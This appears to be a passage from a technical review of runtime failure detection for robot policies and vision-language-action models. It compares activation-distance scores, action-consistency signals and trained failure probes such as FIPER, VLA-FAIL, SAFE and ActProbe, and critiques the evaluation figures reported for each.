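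Gondhalekar and colleagues used CKA to compare a network's layers on the same maps. In the failing case, the layers' outputs resembled one another much more than on familiar maps. In the successful case, the representation changed from layer to layer about as much as usual. This finding is about change between layers, so it does not imply that a large difference between platforms is a good sign. The researchers also note that the successful networks may have faced a smaller shift. Roboticists could make this comparison without pairing frames from two robots, because both layers always process the same input.

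Majumdar and colleagues ran the closest test on a robot policy. They trained two diffusion policies to grasp objects, and each succeeded about 65% of the time. For every new image, they measured how far the policy's internal vector was from its nearest neighbours in the reference set. They set the cut-off so that 35% of ordinary images exceeded it, matching the usual failure rate. They then predicted that the success rate under any new condition would equal the share of images below the cut-off.

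They then created twelve conditions by changing the lighting, the table's colour or height, or the objects and people nearby, and ran each policy at least 20 times in each. For each condition, they altered 100 ordinary images with an image-editing model and made one set of predictions from the results. They made another set from real images taken at the start of each trial.

| Policy | Images | Rank correlation with success | Average error of predicted success rate |
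|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with a motion planner | Edited | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Diffusion with a motion planner | Real | 0.6 | 20 points |
| Diffusion only | Edited | 0.7 | 19 points |
| Diffusion only | Real | 0.8 | 21 points |

The method correctly ranked a changed table height, which cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, as far more harmful than a person standing nearby. Majumdar and colleagues consider a prediction error of 19 points roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That seems generous, because for success rates near 50%, the measured rate would differ from the true one by only about 9 points on average through chance alone. The rankings are therefore more useful than the predicted rates.

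All the tests used the same robot, and the predictions used only the first image of each rollout. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the method can't detect a change that leaves the image unaltered, such as a heavier object. The results support using activation distances to rank changes of scene, but it remains open whether the distances would also rank changes to the robot's body or motors.

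Distance may also stop predicting success once the training data cover the test conditions well. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares a real arm's success with the physical distance from an object to the nearest training position. After training on 12 demonstrations, the arm tended to succeed less often on objects further away (a correlation of −0.53 over ten positions). With 200 demonstrations, every position had a training example within about a centimetre, and the relation disappeared.

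### Why replay can't show where the policy would go

In a replay, the next observation comes from the recording regardless of what the policy outputs. Suppose the new platform makes the policy move the gripper 2 millimetres too far left at every step. In the replay, each step starts from where the human operator had put the gripper, so the error never exceeds 2 millimetres. If the policy were controlling the robot and nothing corrected it, the gripper would be 10 centimetres off after 50 steps, in a position that no recording contains.

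The problem is worse when the person driving the arm is skilled. A driver who notices that the new arm responds late will brake early, so the recordings contain few overshoots. The frozen policy would brake as it did on the old arm, overshoot, and reach the states that the driver avoided.

*FreeSpeed* includes a measurement that can only be made while the policy controls the robot. Each time the policy replans, the measurement pairs how inconsistent its actions are with how far the next observation's features are from the training data. A replay can't show how the first affects the second, because the policy's actions don't affect what it sees next.

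Engineers can cover more situations by having the driver miss the cup on purpose, by 1, 3 and 5 centimetres, and then recover, but the policy may make different mistakes from the ones the driver chooses. To estimate roughly how much this matters, engineers can compare activations from a person's driving with those from the policy's own rollouts on the old platform, where they can record both. If the two already differ considerably there, a reassuring replay on the new platform is weak evidence of how the policy will behave.

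## Detecting unfamiliar activations without examples of failure

A detector has to work from the policy's activations during the rollout. Failed rollouts would help fit the detector, but collecting them can damage the robot, and they are unlikely to cover every kind of failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, show one policy failing in six ways at the simple task of putting a square on a peg. Sometimes the square slipped out of the gripper early, sometimes late, and sometimes it ended up tilted on the peg. Many researchers therefore fit detectors only to demonstrations or successful rollouts and treat a large departure from them as a warning.

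### Mahalanobis distance

A simple detector of this kind stores the average μ of the training activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each unit varies and which units vary together. At each step, it computes the Mahalanobis distance of the current activation vector x:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose two units average 0, vary independently, and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. The point (2, 0) is two standard deviations from the average, so it scores 2. The point (0, 1) scores 5, although it is only half as far from the average in ordinary distance. If both units instead have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, then (1, 1) scores about 1.0 and (1, −1) scores about 4.5, because the units rarely move in opposite directions.

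For d units, each step takes about d² multiplications. That is 256 for the 16 hidden units of the *RAPTOR* drone policy. For a layer of 1,024 units it is about a million, which is small compared with the rest of a VLA's computation.

Estimating Σ is harder than using it, because for 1,024 units it has 524,800 distinct entries. With fewer than 1,025 training vectors, the data don't vary at all in at least one direction, so Σ has no inverse. Engineers can make Σ invertible by adding a small constant to every unit's variance. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adds 10⁻⁶. A direction without any variation then has a standard deviation of 0.001, so a change of 0.01 along it gives a distance of 10. This sensitivity helps detect new situations, but it can also cause false alarms if the training sample was too small to include some harmless variation.

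Estimating Σ from a small sample makes even ordinary activations look unfamiliar. With 1,024 units, the training vectors' squared distances average 1,024. If the activations follow a normal distribution, new vectors from the same distribution average about 2,100 when Σ is estimated from 2,000 independent training vectors, and about 1,080 when it is estimated from 20,000. Frames from the same rollout are correlated, so 20,000 of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller independent sample. Engineers should therefore choose the alarm threshold using rollouts kept out of the estimate.

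The Mahalanobis distance also treats normal activations as a single cluster, so it would not flag a value of 0.5 in the earlier example, where the unit was always close to 0.1 or 0.9. PCA-kmeans avoids this problem by compressing the activations to their main directions of variation and storing the centres of many clusters (64 in the version Xu and colleagues tested). It scores a new activation by its distance to the nearest centre.

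### On-off patterns and value ranges

Some earlier detectors came from research on self-driving cars. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) ran the training images through a trained image classifier again. For each class, they stored the on/off patterns of its ReLU units for the images it classified correctly. In use, the monitor warns if the current pattern isn't in the set for the predicted class. They stored each set as a decision diagram, so a lookup takes at most one check per unit. This works for up to about 200 units.

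One monitor for stop signs used 21 of the 84 units in a layer. It found unseen patterns in 32.92% of images, although the network misclassified only about 3.27%. A later version also accepted patterns that differed from a stored one in a few units.

| Units allowed to differ | Images with an unseen pattern | Share of those images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
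| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With a tolerance of three units, more than half the warnings were about real mistakes. The 3.27% appears to cover all 43 types of sign, so it is only roughly comparable with these figures. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so neither the scene nor the camera had changed systematically.

An on-off monitor would detect a unit that switches on for the first time, but it can't distinguish an activation of 0.5 from one of 50. The value-range monitor described in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) can, because it stores each unit's lowest and highest activation on the training data and warns if any unit leaves its range. This takes two stored numbers and two comparisons per unit. However, it would miss the point (1, −1) in the correlated example above, because each unit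 is within its own range. Cheng also proposes dividing each unit's range into several intervals and storing the combinations that occur, which detects some of these cases.

Cheng tested such monitors on a small vehicle on a laboratory race track, where a network chose the route from camera images. To reduce false alarms, he calculated how far the activations could move if each training input, or the activations of an earlier layer, changed slightly. The monitor accepted any activations within those bounds. The false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected about as many scenes with darkness, ice or a construction site as before. If these rates apply to single images and the camera takes 10 a second, false alarms would come about every 80 seconds instead of every 16. These tests varied only the scene and kept the same vehicle.

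### Scores learned from successful runs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that uses random network distillation. A target network has random weights that never change, and a second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on data from successful rollouts. At each step, the score is the distance between the two networks' outputs on the current data.

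Since the target's outputs are arbitrary, the predictor is likely to match them only on data similar to its training data. For example, the two networks might output 0.30 and 0.31 for a familiar view of a cup, but −0.80 and 0.20 for a view from a tilted camera. FIPER needs only small networks, of four and six layers, because it applies them to the policy's observation embedding instead of the raw images. It sums the scores over a short window. When Römer and colleagues judged each step separately, the detector raised false alarms on most successful rollouts.

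Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, can use any of several scores. Their own score, logpZO, uses a network that gradually moves observation embeddings towards random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. At each step, the detector moves the current embedding this way and takes the squared length of the result as the score. Familiar embeddings end up where such noise is common, and unfamiliar ones tend to end up further out. For a single normally distributed unit with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the network would have to subtract 0.4 and divide by 0.1. An activation of 0.9 would then become 5 and score 25, the square of its Mahalanobis distance.

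This score can have the same weakness as the Mahalanobis distance. For the unit that was always close to 0.1 or 0.9, the movement to noise can't change the order of the points, because there is only one dimension. The lower group becomes the negative half of the noise and the upper group the positive half, so 0.5 ends up near 0 and gets the lowest score. A full density estimate would rate 0.5 as very unlikely, because it would also account for how much the movement stretches the space around each point. Xu and colleagues left this stretching out of logpZO because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. It is unclear how often the problem arises in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

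Computing logpZO took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step on a graphics card. STAC, an earlier detector, took 1.45 seconds, which is too slow for most real robots, because at every step it generates 256 possible action chunks and compares them with those from the previous step.

In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate how often the training data contained situations like the robot's current one. They assign a random list of +1s and −1s to each step of every successful demonstration, then train a small network to predict the list from a frozen VLA's activations, the robot's physical state and the step number. If a situation occurs once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the average squared output is 1. If it occurs n times, the best prediction is the average of n random lists. The +1s and −1s mostly cancel, so the average squared output is about 1/n. A situation that occurs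 100 times scores about 0.01, so a low score indicates familiarity.

We can't use this reasoning to predict the score of a situation that never occurred in training. Kang and colleagues found that on very unfamiliar inputs, a network's output often drifts towards the single answer that would work best if the network gave it for every input. Here that answer is the average of all the random lists, which is close to 0, so an extremely strange image could score the same as a very common one. Engineers could check for this by feeding the detector blank or scrambled images.

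The step number lets the network treat an open gripper as normal before a grasp but unusual after it. A slower robot's gripper may still be open at a step where it was always closed in the demonstrations. The score could then rise even though nothing has gone wrong.

### Unfamiliar need not mean failing

All these scores measure unfamiliarity, but engineers want to know whether the robot will fail. Huang and colleagues connect the two by assuming that, at the same point in a task, a situation is more likely to end in success the better the successful demonstrations cover it. This is plausible when a cup has slipped out of the gripper. It is much less plausible when someone has changed the tablecloth, which can make the scene unfamiliar without making the task harder.

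Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with a real two-armed robot. They set the thresholds on successful rollouts in familiar scenes, then tested the robot on folding a crumpled towel next to a spatula it had never seen, or wiping up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly all the successful rollouts. The researchers point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

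The thresholds worked better in simulation, where the researchers raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through each rollout. Moving the camera was the study's only change to the platform, and the robot's body stayed the same. Across the simulated tests, logpZO ranked in the top three of nine scores in 11 of 16 comparisons.

The best score in each setting reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the detector flags and the share of successes that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy engineers could expect, because they wouldn't know in advance which score would do best.

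Römer and colleagues tried to separate unfamiliar situations from failing ones by adding a second signal, the policy's uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation, sorts the planned positions into bins and calculates their entropy, which is high when the positions are spread over many bins. If half the chunks pass 10 centimetres to the left of a post and half pass 10 centimetres to the right, they fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. If they were spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins, each a centimetre wide, the chunks would be closer together, but the entropy would be 3 bits and the policy would have no clear plan.

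FIPER raises an alarm only if both the unfamiliarity and the entropy exceed their thresholds. The researchers tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. They kept the same robot for each task but changed the objects and starting conditions, such as the size of the blocks or the position of a chair the robot had to push. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Detection time is the average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the time limit.

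| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 61% | 9% |
| Random network distillation on actions | 62% | 34% |
| STAC | 68% | 42% |
| logpZO | 69% | 35% |
| FIPER, unfamiliarity only | 67% | 18% |
| FIPER, entropy only | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER, both required | 78% | 30% |

PCA-kmeans was fast mainly because it flagged almost everything, including 76% of successful rollouts. For every method, the researchers used the window length and type of threshold that had done best across all five tasks, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

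The task of pushing a T-shaped block illustrates the objection. With blocks of varying shape and size, the unfamiliarity score alone reached a balanced accuracy of only 55%. Its correct alarms came on average 2% of the way through an attempt, which suggests that it was reacting to the new blocks whether or not the policy could push them. The entropy score reached 71%, and requiring both signals also gave 71%, so unfamiliarity added nothing on this task. It helped more when the robot pushed a chair, where each signal alone reached 80% and the two together reached 96%.

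Requiring both signals reduced false alarms. With the same type of threshold, FIPER detected 91% of failures and raised a false alarm on 35% of successes. An alarm on either signal would have detected every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

### From unfamiliarity to a chance of success

Huang and colleagues also convert their score into a probability of success, using some failed rollouts to fit a curve with two parameters. The curve doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC within a set of tasks still measures how well the score works without failure data. They tested the method with π0.5 on simulated LIBERO tasks, without changing the robot. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

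| Method | AUROC for failure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the usual success rate | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| DeepSVDD, another detector trained on successes | 0.571 | 0.096 |
| Logistic regression, trained on successes and failures | 0.731 | 0.072 |
| VLAConf | 0.876 | 0.068 |

This result may not be due to the activations alone. Without the step number, the Brier score was 0.088, close to that of the constant prediction. Failed rollouts often run until the time limit, so a large step number can indicate failure.

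Huang and colleagues also tested harder versions of LIBERO that change, among other things, the objects, camera, lighting and robot state. On these versions, VLAConf predicted success better than a method based on the VLA's own action probabilities. But the researchers refitted the curve on labelled rollouts from each changed set, so the test doesn't show whether probabilities fitted under familiar conditions remain accurate after a change.

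In another experiment, an expert policy briefly took over in the 10% of rollouts with the highest scores. Success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, whereas helping in a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. When the expert helped in 30% of rollouts, success was lower, at 92.0%. The researchers selected the rollouts using scores from complete recordings, which wouldn't be available while a robot is running.

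The results on a real arm are weaker than the paper suggests. The last column of the table below shows the Brier score from always predicting the task's own success rate.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Putting a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

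VLAConf did slightly worse than the constant on all three tasks. The comparison favours the constant a little, because the constant uses success rates that nobody would know beforehand. Still, these Brier scores provide no evidence that VLAConf could tell good rollouts from bad ones on the real robot.

### Combining activations with overlapping plans

VLA-FAIL combines the Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether the policy sticks to its plans. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller VLA, after training each on 100 demonstrations per real task.

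Both VLAs turn random noise into a chunk of 20 or 30 actions, and each position in the chunk has its own vector of 1,024 activations just before the last layer. To keep the noise from changing these vectors, the detector always uses the same noise and records the activations at the start of denoising. It stores a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position. At every decision, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance at each position and takes the largest.

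The other signal compares successive chunks. If the VLA plans 20 actions but the robot carries out only 10 before the next decision, the last 10 actions of the old chunk cover the same period as the first 10 of the new one. The detector averages the differences between the two sets of planned hand positions. It then divides by the distance the hand is due to cover in that period, because the same mismatch matters more in a delicate movement. If the plans differ by 1 centimetre throughout, the score is 0.05 when the hand is due to move 20 centimetres and 0.5 when it is due to move only 2.

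A single change of plan may be justified, so the detector smooths this score. Each new value gets a weight of 0.1, and the previous smoothed score gets 0.9. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score is 0.1 after one decision and 0.65 after ten. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the Mahalanobis distance or the smoothed plan score exceeds its threshold.

The researchers ran around 80 rollouts per model on most of six real tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving a toy carrot into a pot. About a third to a half of the rollouts had unfamiliar positions, colours or objects, but the task was always possible and the robot stayed the same. Every rollout ran to the time limit, even after a success, so that a detector couldn't recognise failures by their length. The researchers also used LIBERO-Plus, one of the harder versions of LIBERO, with at least 2,300 simulated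 rollouts in each of four sets of tasks.

The first number in each cell of the table summarises accuracy as the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of failures detected), and higher is better. The second summarises how late the alarms come, and lower is better. Both depend on how often the policy fails, so numbers are comparable only within a column. The columns for real tasks average the published results for the six tasks.

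| Detector | X-VLA, real | π0.5, real | X-VLA, simulated | π0.5, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy score from FIPER | 0.91 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.40 | 0.82 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.43 |
| Denoising error on the planned actions | 0.93 / 0.21 | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.55 |
| STAC | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.78 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| Plan agreement only | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.31 | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.46 |
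| Mahalanobis distance only | 0.91 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| VLA-FAIL, either signal | 0.94 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.31 | 0.94 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.47 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks. It avoided the worst results of each signal. With X-VLA, for example, the Mahalanobis distance was weak on the cup-stacking task and plan agreement was weaker on the drawer-filling task. But on average, plan agreement alone was at least as accurate as the combination in all four columns. Adding the activations led to earlier alarms for X-VLA but had no clear benefit for π0.5.

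VLA-FAIL needs much less computation than the methods in the first three rows, which needed 32 samples per decision and were too slow to run live. It increased the time per decision from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 for π0.5. Fitting the averages and covariance matrices took a little over an hour for a block-stacking task, nearly all of it spent computing activations.

The researchers also tested individual parts of the method:

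- Using one average and covariance matrix for all positions in the chunk made the distance less accurate. For X-VLA in the toy kitchen, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 1.00 to 0.67.
- Leaving out the division by planned movement made little difference on most real tasks, but lowered accuracy from 0.96 to 0.75 on one simulated set.
- Reducing the overlap between chunks weakened plan agreement, though even one overlapping action carried some information.
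- Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with random network distillation or logpZO gave similar average results, but preparation took more than twice as long.

The choice of activations mattered more than the choice of score. When random network distillation used activations from random noise and all denoising steps, its accuracy on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49. Even with fixed noise, the result depends on which noise vector the engineers choose. Across three noise vectors, the 95% confidence interval for the distance score's accuracy on π0.5 in the toy kitchen ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

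The two signals tended to detect different failures. Plan agreement worked well for detecting jerky movement. The Mahalanobis distance was better when the policy kept repeating the same failed attempt or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the scene. Both could miss a robot that confidently stopped or ignored its instruction, because its activations looked familiar and its plans agreed.

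### Requiring both signals or either one

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals do, while VLA-FAIL raises one when either does. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of failures and raise false alarms on 20% of successes, independently of each other. Requiring both would catch 64% of failures and raise false alarms on 4% of successes. Accepting either would catch 96% of failures and raise false alarms on 36% of successes.

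In VLA-FAIL's tests of π0.5 on the drawer task, raising an alarm when either signal crossed its threshold caught more failures but also flagged more successful runs. With thresholds set from 20 successful rollouts, the Mahalanobis distance alone caught 61% of failures and flagged 12% of successes. Plan agreement alone caught 50% and flagged 25%. Using either signal caught 69% and flagged 33%. The extra false alarms may be worthwhile if a missed failure could injure someone, but less so if each alarm only sends a worker to check a robot that is working normally.

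Requiring both signals only partly answers the objection. It prevents false alarms when the policy still has a clear plan in a scene that looks new, but it can't detect a policy that is confidently wrong, as the one with the mirrored camera might be.

A new platform could also make the activations useless for either rule. Suppose the new arm is a different colour and appears in every image, so that the activations exceed their threshold at every step. A detector that accepts either signal would then raise an alarm at the start of every rollout, while the alarm in a detector that requires both would depend on the action signal alone. Xu, Römer, Huang, Seligmann and their colleagues all kept the same robot body and motors, so their results don't show how often this would happen. Engineers could refit the detector on the new platform, but they would first need successful rollouts there.

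## Learning to recognise failure from activations

A detector fitted only to successful rollouts measures how unfamiliar the activations are. If engineers also have recordings of failures, they can train a failure probe to distinguish activations in failing rollouts from those in successful ones. A new tablecloth won't necessarily trigger this probe if the training data included many successful rollouts with new tablecloths.

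To train a failure detector, engineers run the frozen policy many times, record its activations at every step and note whether each rollout succeeded. They set aside some rollouts, and preferably some whole tasks, for testing. They then train a small network on the rest to turn the activations into a score, which should be high when the rollout is going to fail.

### One label for a whole rollout

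Recording that a rollout failed is much easier than recording when it began to fail. Suppose a robot picks up a carrot, carries it towards a bowl and drops it at step 70 of 100. Labelling every step "failure" would give the first 69 steps, in which the robot behaved correctly, the same label as the last 31.

Such labels still contain some information. Suppose half of all rollouts fail, the approach to the carrot looks the same in all of them, and the robot drops the carrot only in failed rollouts. The most accurate probe would then output a failure probability of 0.5 during the approach and nearly 1 after a drop. With few rollouts and many activations, however, a probe may instead learn a detail of the approach, such as a shadow, that happened to be more common in the failed rollouts.

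People can also find it hard to tell when a policy has failed. For *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLAs, Gu, Ju and colleagues had annotators watch videos of failed rollouts. Some policies froze and might still have recovered, while others kept missing the same grasp until time ran out. The annotators marked when they would have taken over, typically a few seconds after the policy got stuck. If a rollout looked fine until the time limit, they marked its end.

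### How SAFE scores a rollout

SAFE uses activation vectors from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into actions. Each decision produces many vectors, for example one for each planned action and denoising step. SAFE reduces them to one by averaging them or by taking the first or last, depending on which works best on the training tasks.

In the SAFE-MLP version, a two-layer network converts the vector at each step into a number between 0 and 1. The score s_t is the sum of these numbers up to step t. If the network outputs 0.1 for 50 steps and 0.8 for the next 50, the score is 5 at step 50 and 45 at step 100. Training minimises the sum of s_t over all steps of a successful rollout and the sum of t − s_t over all steps of a failed one.

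This loss gives early steps more weight because each output counts towards the score at its own step and at every later one. In a rollout of 100 steps, the first output affects the loss 100 times as strongly as the last. The steps with the most influence on training are therefore ones when the robot has usually not failed yet. This may help the probe predict failures early, but it also encourages the probe to learn which scenes and instructions tend to lead to failure. In simulation with π0-FAST, a variant of π0, SAFE-MLP predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the probe must have been responding to the starting scene, the instruction or the policy's first plan.

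The other version, SAFE-LSTM, is a small recurrent network that outputs a probability at each step. Training pushes this probability towards 1 at every step of a failed rollout and towards 0 at every step of a successful one. Either version trains in about a minute and adds less than a millisecond per decision.

The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout when the robot succeeds, so a rollout's length would again have revealed whether it failed. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues compared all rollouts of a LIBERO task at the length of the shortest one. On the real robot, every rollout of a task ran for the same number of steps.

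The table shows AUROC on tasks in the probe's training data and on tasks outside it. The last column is for a simpler method, which compares the distance to the nearest activations from successful rollouts with that to the nearest ones from failed rollouts. SimplerEnv is a simulator that imitates two real robots.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen | Nearest neighbours, unseen |
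|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

In some simulated settings, the probes did as well or nearly as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones. On the real arm, SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones, although the robot and the policy stayed the same. The tests on the arm used 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures each.

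Gu and colleagues suspect that the failures on the real arm had less in common than those in simulation. In simulation, π0-FAST usually failed in the same way on every task. Its actions became unstable, and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. In a t-SNE plot, the activations from these failures fell in one region, whatever the task. The plot for the real arm had no such region.

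If that explanation is right, a probe carries over to new tasks when the policy fails on them in familiar ways. A new platform can add new ways to fail. For example, a slower gripper might close after the arm has started to lift, which no training rollout would have shown. SAFE wasn't tested for this kind of transfer. The two SimplerEnv robots used separately trained copies of π0 with different activations, so each needed its own probe. SAFE leaves open whether a probe would transfer between robot bodies or from simulation to reality.

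### Finding where a rollout went wrong

In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) also train a probe from one label per rollout, but they don't apply that label to every step. Their probe is a recurrent network trained with two penalties.

The first penalty compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

max(0, m − highest score in failure + highest score in success),

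where m is the required margin. Only the peak of the failed rollout has to be high, so the probe can give low scores to the steps that went well. The second penalty applies within a failed rollout. It treats the largest rise in score from one step to the next as the start of the failure, and requires the average score from then on to exceed the average before it by a margin.

Suppose a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the highest score in a successful rollout is 0.4, and both margins are 0.5. The first penalty is 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.1, so training raises the highest score in the failed rollout and lowers the highest score in the successful one. The failed rollout's scores rise most at the fourth step. They average 0.17 before that step and 0.75 from then on. The difference of 0.58 exceeds the margin, so the second penalty is zero.

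Neither penalty requires the rise to occur when the robot starts to fail. The probe could react to the bowl coming into view if that happened more often in failed rollouts. Park and colleagues checked for this by comparing the time of the largest rise with the time people marked as the start of failure. The two times were close, and using the marked times instead gave comparable performance. The method's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than the best competing classifier's. The tests covered three VLAs in simulation and on a real arm, and held out tasks rather than robots.

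The exact labels may matter less for simpler probes. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector either with the label 1 at every step of a failed rollout or with a label that rose steadily from 0 to 1. Neither was consistently better. After the first quarter of a rollout, AUROC on unseen tasks with a VLA called GR00T was 0.73 with constant labels and 0.77 with rising ones, but on seen tasks with OpenVLA it was 0.77 with constant labels and 0.74 with rising ones. The detector receives only two measurements of the policy's actions at each step, along with the step number and the task, so it has less opportunity to learn irrelevant details than a probe that reads a thousand activations.

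### High AUROC with frequent false warnings

In a 2026 experiment with OpenVLA, a probe had an excellent AUROC but was still impractical. The researchers froze the model and covered part of its camera image with a black rectangle. Across 100 rollouts on five LIBERO-10 tasks, success fell from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on activations from layer 16 to recognise the steps just before a failure. Within the failed rollouts, its AUROC was 0.972.

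Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), the measure of accuracy in the VLA-FAIL tests, was only 0.352. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, where precision is the share of flagged steps that come just before a failure. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of all steps that come just before a failure. That share was probably only about 3%, because another monitor in the same test had an AUPRC of 0.035 and an AUROC of 0.585, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives. If so, 0.352 is about ten times better than guessing.

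The two measures differ so much because positive steps are rare. Suppose a recording has 30 steps just before a failure and 1,000 others, and a threshold flags 27 of the 30 and 5% of the rest. AUROC uses the false alarm rate, which is only 5%. But that 5% amounts to 50 false alarms against 27 correct ones, so the precision is 35%.

False warnings were also frequent on rollouts with an unaltered image. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of scores from such rollouts exceeded it, and required two scores in a row above it for a warning. The monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout. Some may have been justified, since 43% of these rollouts failed, but one warning for each failed rollout would average only 0.43 per rollout.

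Even the AUROC of 0.972 is probably too optimistic. The rollouts for fitting and testing shared tasks, object positions, starting states and a random seed, so the test may have included near-copies of the training data. The failure times came from simple rules, such as the target getting hardly any closer for 25 steps. If no rule applied, the time limit counted as the failure time, so a probe could score well on some rollouts by detecting that they had run for a long time.

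### What happens when the images change

The researchers then applied the same probe, without refitting it, to failed rollouts in which the camera image shifted from step to step. AUROC fell to 0.689. This is still better than guessing (0.5), which is some evidence that the probe hadn't only learned to recognise the black rectangle. However, the probe lost 60% of its advantage over guessing, even though the robot's body, motors and tasks hadn't changed.

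Some shifts would leave a linear probe's AUROC unaffected. If a new platform adds the same vector d to every activation vector x, the score becomes

w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d,

where w holds the probe's weights and b is a constant. Adding w·d to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it could raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 100%.

A fall in AUROC means that the new conditions changed the order of the scores. This can happen if the policy fails in new ways, or if the activations shift more at some steps than at others, as they probably did when the image moved by a different amount each time. A camera in a new but fixed position might lower the AUROC less, though a fixed shift of the image need not shift all activations equally. Engineers therefore can't assume that a probe's AUROC on the old platform applies to the new one. To measure it there, they need to collect both successful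 and failed rollouts on the new platform, which they hoped to avoid.

### Using the actions instead

*ActProbe* argues against using activations to detect failure. In a VLA's later layers, the appearance of the scene and the policy's behaviour are mixed together, so a small probe tends to learn what the training tasks look like. The paper proposes using only the actions the policy outputs.

ActProbe calculates two numbers at each decision. The first is the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap. If the old plan was to move the hand 2 and then 3 centimetres, and the new plan is to move it 2 and then 5 over the same period, the average is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The second is the size of the new plan, the square root of the sum of its squared actions, which may rise when the robot makes large corrections. A small recurrent network combines the two numbers with the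 step number and an encoding of the instruction.

The table shows AUROC after the first quarter of each rollout. RoboCasa is a simulator of household tasks.

| Policy and tasks | ActProbe, seen | SAFE-MLP, seen | ActProbe, unseen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
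| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The two methods are about equal on average on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks ActProbe averages 0.74 and SAFE-MLP 0.65. This gap is consistent with activation probes overfitting to the training tasks.

However, much of ActProbe's advantage may come from the instruction. Across five categories of RoboCasa tasks with GR00T, its AUROC averaged 0.77 with the correct instruction and 0.67 without one, compared with 0.66 for SAFE-MLP. If the researchers removed the instruction only during testing, these numbers exaggerate the instruction's importance, because ActProbe had learned to rely on it. Still, it would be worth giving SAFE-MLP the same encoding of the instruction before concluding that activations are the problem.

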